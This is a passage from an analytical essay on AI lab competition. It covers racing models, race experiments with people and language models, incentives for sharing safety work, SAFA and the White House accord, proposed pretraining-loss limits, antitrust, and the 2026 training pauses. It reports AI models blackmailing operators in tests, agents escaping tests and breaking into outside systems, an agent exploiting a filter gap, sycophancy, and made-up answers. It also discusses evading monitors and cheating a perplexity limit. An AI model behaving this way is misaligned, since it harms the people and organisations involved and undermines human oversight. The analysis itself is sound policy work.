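The longest lag the companies can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before, pacing can hold with a lag of up to about two and a half years at a hazard of 0.20, but only about five months at 0.16. At 0.25 or above, it can hold with any lag because a company wouldn't want to race even in secret. Below 0.15, pacing fails even with perfect openness. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. It can't guarantee pacing, however, because racing together remains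 an equilibrium in this version of the model, whatever the lag.

Labs can shorten the lag by letting outsiders track their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR. Evaluators shorten the lag only if rival labs learn the results. A report that only the evaluated lab sees may improve its safety work, but it doesn't help another lab decide whether to keep pacing. The evaluator only needs to share a trustworthy measure of how capable the lab's best internal model is, not how the lab made its progress.

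Openness looks more useful here than in the Armstrong model, because labs trying to slow down together can use what they learn about each other to respond if one breaks its promise. Without an agreement, though, learning that a rival is close behind could still make a lab hurry.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models breaking out during tests. If internal models are dangerous, a lab that races in secret takes on risk before it earns any extra profit, so cheating is less attractive than it would be if they were harmless. But a lab could also use its hidden model to speed up its own research, which would make its secret lead grow faster.

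### Copying the winner

Companies may copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well rather than work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race one another in pairs, with successful strategies spreading by imitation. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

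Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and work *s* times as fast. But they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and this risk is highest if they are always unsafe. In each round, others may also discover that they are skipping precautions, in which case they earn nothing that round.

In a short race for a very large prize, the outcome for each developer depends on who finishes first. If all developers are unsafe, they all finish *s* times as fast, which is better for them unless the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5. But safe strategies spread only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent for the same *s*. The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half of it against another unsafe one, a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins half the prize against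 another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, so its total is a third as large.

Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Copying the rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because a developer who starts out safe falls behind in the first round and never catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model without a lag, a company can respond before its rival gains any lead. A threat to respond therefore works only if the response is quick compared with the length of the race.

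Long races are better for safety because the earnings in each round matter more than the final prize. Developers who act safely or copy their rivals then do well if unsafe developers are likely enough to suffer setbacks or be caught. But Han and colleagues warn that close monitoring can also discourage worthwhile risks when setbacks are unlikely.

Competitors can also punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slows them down. If the prize is large and the punishment stops the rival completely, safe development can win throughout the range of conditions where it would otherwise lose. When the risk is low, the same punishment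 does harm because it holds back useful work. Rewarding safe developers with shared knowledge or staff avoids that problem.

### Do people hold back in a race game?

These models assume that companies either calculate well or copy success. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave. Participants, recruited online and paired anonymously, each played a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose "safe", which moved them forward one step, or "unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After every round, they saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

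The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only winners risked a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

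The table gives the average earnings per player if both always make the same choice in a nine-round race, the expected length. The last column shows how often the 338 people in the main analysis chose the unsafe option from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
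| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

People chose unsafe more than half the time, even when two players who always did so would have lost almost everything. The researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe less often with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent maximum, but they found no difference. The group with a 10 per cent maximum did choose unsafe more often, but the researchers added it later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

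The rules may explain some of the unsafe play. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe step in nine rounds is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, that single step carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player earns about 99 units on average instead of 59. As in the Armstrong model, a player gains by being slightly less careful than a careful rival, which gives the rival good reason to respond.

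In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. How much risk players accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. This suggests that unsafe play can spread between people with no particular taste for risk. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's choice caused the other's.

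The evidence is weaker for the effect in the title, that falling behind leads people to be unsafe. Players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe after rounds in which both players had been safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After rounds in which a player had been unsafe and their opponent safe, the estimated effect of being further behind was small and in the opposite direction.

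These results point to a risk of openness. The players could see everything their rivals did, which should make it easier to sustain restraint by threatening to respond, but it also let them copy each other's unsafe choices. Unlike labs, though, the players couldn't talk, make promises or agree on what to do after a lapse. If labs use these means to reach an understanding, seeing what a rival does may give them a reason to hold back.

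The game is a poor guide to how often companies would cut safety, because a company has managers, investors, lawyers and a reputation, and far more at stake than £2. The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, so the experiment didn't test whether people hold back to avoid a shared disaster. It does show that a higher personal cost of unsafe development may not be enough to change behavior, even when players know the exact risk. That is some reason to doubt that labs would slow down as neatly as Fudenberg and Koh's companies do when the hazard passes a threshold.

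### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time.

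The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues report how often five of the models chose unsafe at each level of maximum risk, with each figure covering ten whole races.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
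| 90% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models chose the safe option more often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady trend. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. This is close to the strategy that would earn a pair of players the most.

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its choices depended very little on its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating the models as stand-ins for human players.

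It's also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a test of this understanding, a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. A model can therefore make a choice that looks strategic without knowing who is ahead.

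Adding competitors had no consistent effect in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the effect of competition can't be isolated from these results.

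The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company used such a model to plan its releases, a one-sentence change to the prompt could determine whether the model recommended racing or caution.

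## Which safety work do rival labs share?

Rival labs should find it easier to share safety research than to slow down together, because a lab can publish a method without delaying a release. But using the method may make a rival more competitive as well as safer.

### When does publishing pay?

Suppose a lab has invented a method that makes its models safer and already uses it. It has spent the research money whatever it does next, so it only has to compare the effects of publishing. Publishing pays if

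*a* × *r* × *V* > *k* + *L*

Here *a* is the chance that rivals adopt the method, *r* is how much adoption lowers the chance that a rival causes a disaster, and *V* is the loss that disaster would cause the lab. On the other side, *k* is the cost of preparing the work for publication, and *L* is the value of the advantage the lab loses when rivals have the method.

Suppose a disaster would cost a lab $500 billion. If the lab publishes a safety method, rivals have a 50 per cent chance of adopting it, and their adoption would cut the risk of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The lab's expected gain from publishing is then $250 million. If publication costs $5 million, the lab should publish as long as the competitive advantage it gives up is worth less than $245 million.

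A selfish lab will publish too little, because it ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Five labs with the same stake would gain $1.25 billion between them from the method, before counting the public. The lost advantage is zero-sum, since the publisher's lost sales go to its rivals. A lab with an advantage worth $400 million would therefore keep the method secret, even though the five labs together would be over $1.2 billion better off if it published.

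Enmity makes this worse. If a lab values its own success at $1 trillion and has an enmity of 0.5, it values a rival's safe success at $500 billion, the *V* in the example. With an enmity of 0.9, that value falls to $100 billion, and the gain from publishing falls from $250 million to $50 million. The distrust that Zarkesh described at Anthropic could therefore reduce sharing even among people who don't care about profit.

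The answer also depends on the kind of work. These figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and *V* is still $500 billion.

| Safety work | Gain from lower risk | Cost of publishing | Advantage lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | 250 | 5 | 50 | +195 |
| Method that also raises capability | 250 | 5 | 400 | −155 |
| Test results for its own model | 50 | 5 | 80 | −35 |
| Incident report | 200 | 10 | 150 | +40 |
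| Security finding, sent privately | 90 | 5 | 10 | +75 |

Labs have weak incentives to share test results because rivals learn little from another model's scores, while customers learn where it fails. An incident report is also embarrassing, but rivals can use it to check their own systems for the same fault. A lab can send a security finding to the few companies that need it without telling attackers or customers.

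Labs often find it hard to predict whether a safety method will raise capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI from human judgements of its behavior, partly to give it goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. A lab that expected a method to lead to such a product today would have a strong reason not to share it.

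Labs can turn a loss from publishing into a gain by trading methods. A lab that publishes a capability-raising method alone loses $155 million in the table. If its rival publishes an equally valuable one, each gets back the $400 million it gave away, and both end up $245 million ahead. But each would do better by taking the rival's method and keeping its own, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Labs can make the trade safer by sharing a little at a time and stopping if the other side does.

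### What the labs have published

Labs have published many methods that are mainly useful for safety. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The labs gave up very little by signing that paper, because it did not reveal how to build a better model.

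Most frontier labs also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Some are candid, such as the card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic reported that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the engineer was about to replace it. A month later, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, found that rivals' models also resorted to blackmail, and released the code for the tests. Publishing the tests probably made the Claude result less embarrassing, since customers could see that other developers' models had the same fault.

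Other labs have been slower. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a card and added one in August. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

Incident reports became more common in 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents. A lab loses less by reporting an incident when its rivals have reported similar ones. Staying silent is also less useful when the affected system's owner might discover the intrusion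 and announce it first.

Labs share some security findings outside the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak encryption threatens the labs' own secrets as much as anyone's, so they had little reason to keep such findings to themselves.

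### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other so that the tests would measure the models more than the filters around them.

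OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them but also made more things up.

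Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its operator in a simulation. All except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

These tests gave each lab a chance to find faults that its own staff had missed, without revealing how either company trained its models. But the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the results couldn't have delayed a launch. Testing a model before release would be more useful for safety, but it would also reveal the upcoming model to a rival.

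The labs kept competing throughout. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, runs a more private exchange. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. After alignment methods, this information should be the most useful to share, because members can warn one another without warning attackers. But outsiders can't tell how much the members share or whether it has prevented any harm.

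### What the labs keep back

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Competitors are often only a few months behind, so a six-month delay would protect most of a lab's advantage, but it would harm safety less than permanent secrecy.

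The staff also described papers the company had stopped altogether. One suggested that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. Another described vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and managers reportedly feared that publishing it would look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it regularly published them under its disclosure policy. If the staff were right, rivalry made it harder to publish bad news about either company's model.

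Some information helps both safety researchers and competitors. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outside researchers could have searched that reasoning for signs of deception, but rivals could also have trained their own models on it.

Anthropic similarly redacted parts of METR's report on how fast the company's research was accelerating. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin strongly suspected the unredacted version contained figures on how well Anthropic's models predict text. METR could use evidence that the public and other labs couldn't see, which is better than nobody outside Anthropic seeing it.

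Nobody outside the labs knows how much safety research they leave unpublished. Some of it would help attackers, such as the exact rules a filter uses to catch questions about weapons. Some probably stays private because researchers would rather start the next experiment than write up one that failed. Google DeepMind researchers did publish a failure in March 2025, reporting that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside models, had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent. A result like that can save other labs months of work, so a lab that thought only about winning might keep it private.

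### The talks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body when Amodei called for coordination on 12 September (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on the body (AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

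The labs first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

By late September, the labs were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. Its working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself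 or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that some members thought had too few resources.

Common rules could encourage labs to share the results they now have most reason to hide. A lab that is the only one to publish its test results looks worse than rivals that publish nothing. If every lab has to publish results from the same tests, a poor score hurts a lab only if others did better. Suppose this cuts the lost advantage in the earlier table from $80 million to $20 million. Publishing then leaves the lab $25 million better off instead of $35 million worse off.

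But SAFA may have no way to make its members follow its rules. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission also supervises FINRA and approves its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would have no such supervisor and that the labs haven't set out its enforcement powers. If a member hid an incident, bad publicity might be the only penalty SAFA could threaten.

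While the labs were planning SAFA, the White House secured a wider agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord promising four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

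The accord now has a firmer timetable than SAFA. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who reports only to a company's board won't help rivals learn from that company's mistakes. Under Anthropic's plan, embedded evaluators would have about as much access as the company's internal risk teams and would report incidents themselves (Anthropic), so the company would have less control over what outsiders learn.

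### A shared limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Zarkesh called this disclosure an olive branch. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower loss. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, has a loss of the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

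Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would train a model past a limit until research on understanding and monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone, after which the limit could move.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. From the results, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders would have found it hard to see this acceleration from released products, partly because OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from later stages of training.

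Anthropic responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve "in kind" and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models, the latest from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI had Anthropic's figures within two weeks of publishing its own. This exchange is good evidence that labs can trade sensitive information step by step, even when they don't trust each other much.

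Kaplan doubted that a limit based on loss would work by itself, because loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

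Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and it would pass any limit on how low perplexity may go. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether a new training method counted as cheating.

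Labs would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. The longer it held, the faster a lab could advance by breaking it, so the temptation to cheat would grow. Larsen and his co-authors still think a limit would help, especially if it also restricted this unused progress. But someone would have to judge whether a lab had complied, and Pachocki didn't say who.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants labs to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. A limit on compute alone would probably miss a lot. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, less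 than many had assumed.

The labs can't yet compare their models' losses directly because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set. SAFA could do this if the labs trusted it with their unreleased models.

### When does cooperation become collusion?

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost always condemn competitors' agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Under that standard, labs should usually be able to exchange test methods, incident reports and security warnings legally. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

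Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but didn't give a detailed legal argument.

American airlines pool safety data in a programme with the Federal Aviation Administration, and no one treats this as a cartel. But in the early 1990s, the Justice Department accused several of them of using a shared fare database to signal future prices to one another, and the airlines settled the case. Labs can similarly tell each other how a model escaped from a test, but discussing prices, customers or the launch dates of their next models would carry a much greater legal risk.

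An agreement that restricts competition may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. If labs agreed to hold back new models because racing is dangerous, their argument would sound similar. They could reply that they were setting a technical standard for products whose safety nobody could yet check.

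Companies can also collude to provide less safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. By the same reasoning, labs could probably legally agree to test every model for at least two weeks, but not to set two weeks as the maximum. A maximum would be tempting because no lab would have to worry about losing customers to a more careful rival.

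Lehane's view is therefore convincing for most exchanges of safety information, but less so for a common limit on development, which OpenAI proposed two months later. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something labs could adopt individually. A lab that sets its own limit without promising anything to a rival hasn't made an agreement. But the limit would be much more useful if each lab could rely on the others to keep it, and that reliance would make it look like an agreement.

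The White House's approval might not protect the labs either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies gained no immunity just because officials had known of their plan and tacitly approved it. A law could remove the legal risk by making a pact between rivals unnecessary. The draft SAFE AI Act, which is bipartisan, would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

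Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower measure that would let labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. This could help even if Lehane is right that such sharing is already legal, because fear of a lawsuit adds to the cost of sharing. In the earlier table, an added cost of $100 million for sending a security finding would turn the $75 million gain into a $25 million loss.

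### Do joint standards protect the leaders?

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would keep out competitors, especially developers of open-source models, by making them follow standards they had no part in writing. Even fair standards can favour large companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a lab that brings in $20 billion, but 20 per cent at a start-up that brings in $100 million.

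SAFA would apply only to the most capable models. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside its first round of assessments. SAFA would therefore burden its founders first, so it is unlikely that they mean to use it to burden their rivals.

That reply is reasonable for now, but SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. A company whose model later met that definition would have to follow rules written by the labs it was trying to catch up with. Similarly, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, once packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they weren't immune from antitrust law.

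A voluntary body can't keep anyone out of the market by itself. It would gain that power if governments, insurers or large customers required its certificate, and the same requirements would also make its standards effective. SAFA could make it harder to exclude competitors by giving smaller developers votes, publishing the evidence for its thresholds and letting companies appeal to someone independent. Its choice of leaders also matters. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and another, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which evaluates the labs.

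Exempting competitors would also give SAFA's members a reason to weaken their own standards, if Meta or an open-source developer could release similar models without the same tests. The three main bills before Congress would avoid some of this problem by giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models from any company. The large labs could still lobby that regulator, but they wouldn't write the rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed.

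## Have labs given up speed for safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some speed for safety in the second half of 2026, without waiting for a law or a shared standard. Most of their pauses followed accidents, and each covered only part of the company's work.

| Lab and date announced | What it gave up | For how long | Rivals' response | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic disclosed a similar pause | Of part of the accident, not the pause |
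| Anthropic, 1 September | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | None known | Review of the accidents planned |
| Anthropic, 12 September | Some secrecy, by letting in embedded evaluators | Ongoing | White House accord backed similar steps | The evaluators themselves |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | No end date given | None known | None known |
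| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None known | None known |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days each time | None known | None known |

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August.

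OpenAI also paused because it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its models need. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026), so a written promise may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI released Astra in early September, about two weeks after the announcement.

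The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so they didn't check whether the company had stopped training or whether its new safeguards worked.

On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. After its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, it had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. This condition is better than a fixed date because teams can't return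 before the security work is done. But the transfers weren't purely a response to the July accidents, since they began in April (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent in a closed test had found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that staff responded three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run that had produced the agent and start a new one with more safety measures. This could be expensive, since the lab loses the compute already used for the run.

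OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November decision is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

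Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the six-week delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving its compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. This is possible, because the loss curve Anthropic published four days later includes an unreleased model from November. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing, someone inside the company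 would probably expose it.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whose job includes checking whether the company keeps its commitments, could settle the question. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators have started work but have not published a report confirming the delay. If they reported when the run was originally due to start and how Anthropic used the compute instead, rivals would have much better reason to believe the company.

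### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate.

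Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late, in January instead of November, but continues its other research in the meantime. The run can use any better methods found by then, so the model arrives later but is more capable than it would have been. Customers may wait six weeks for it, but progress towards dangerous AI hardly slows.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei wants a law to extend it to 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives estimates for both lengths, assuming that labs apply the wait to every improvement while AI takes over more of the research.

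| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model as Lifland and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree with Lifland's but aren't independent evidence, since both depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

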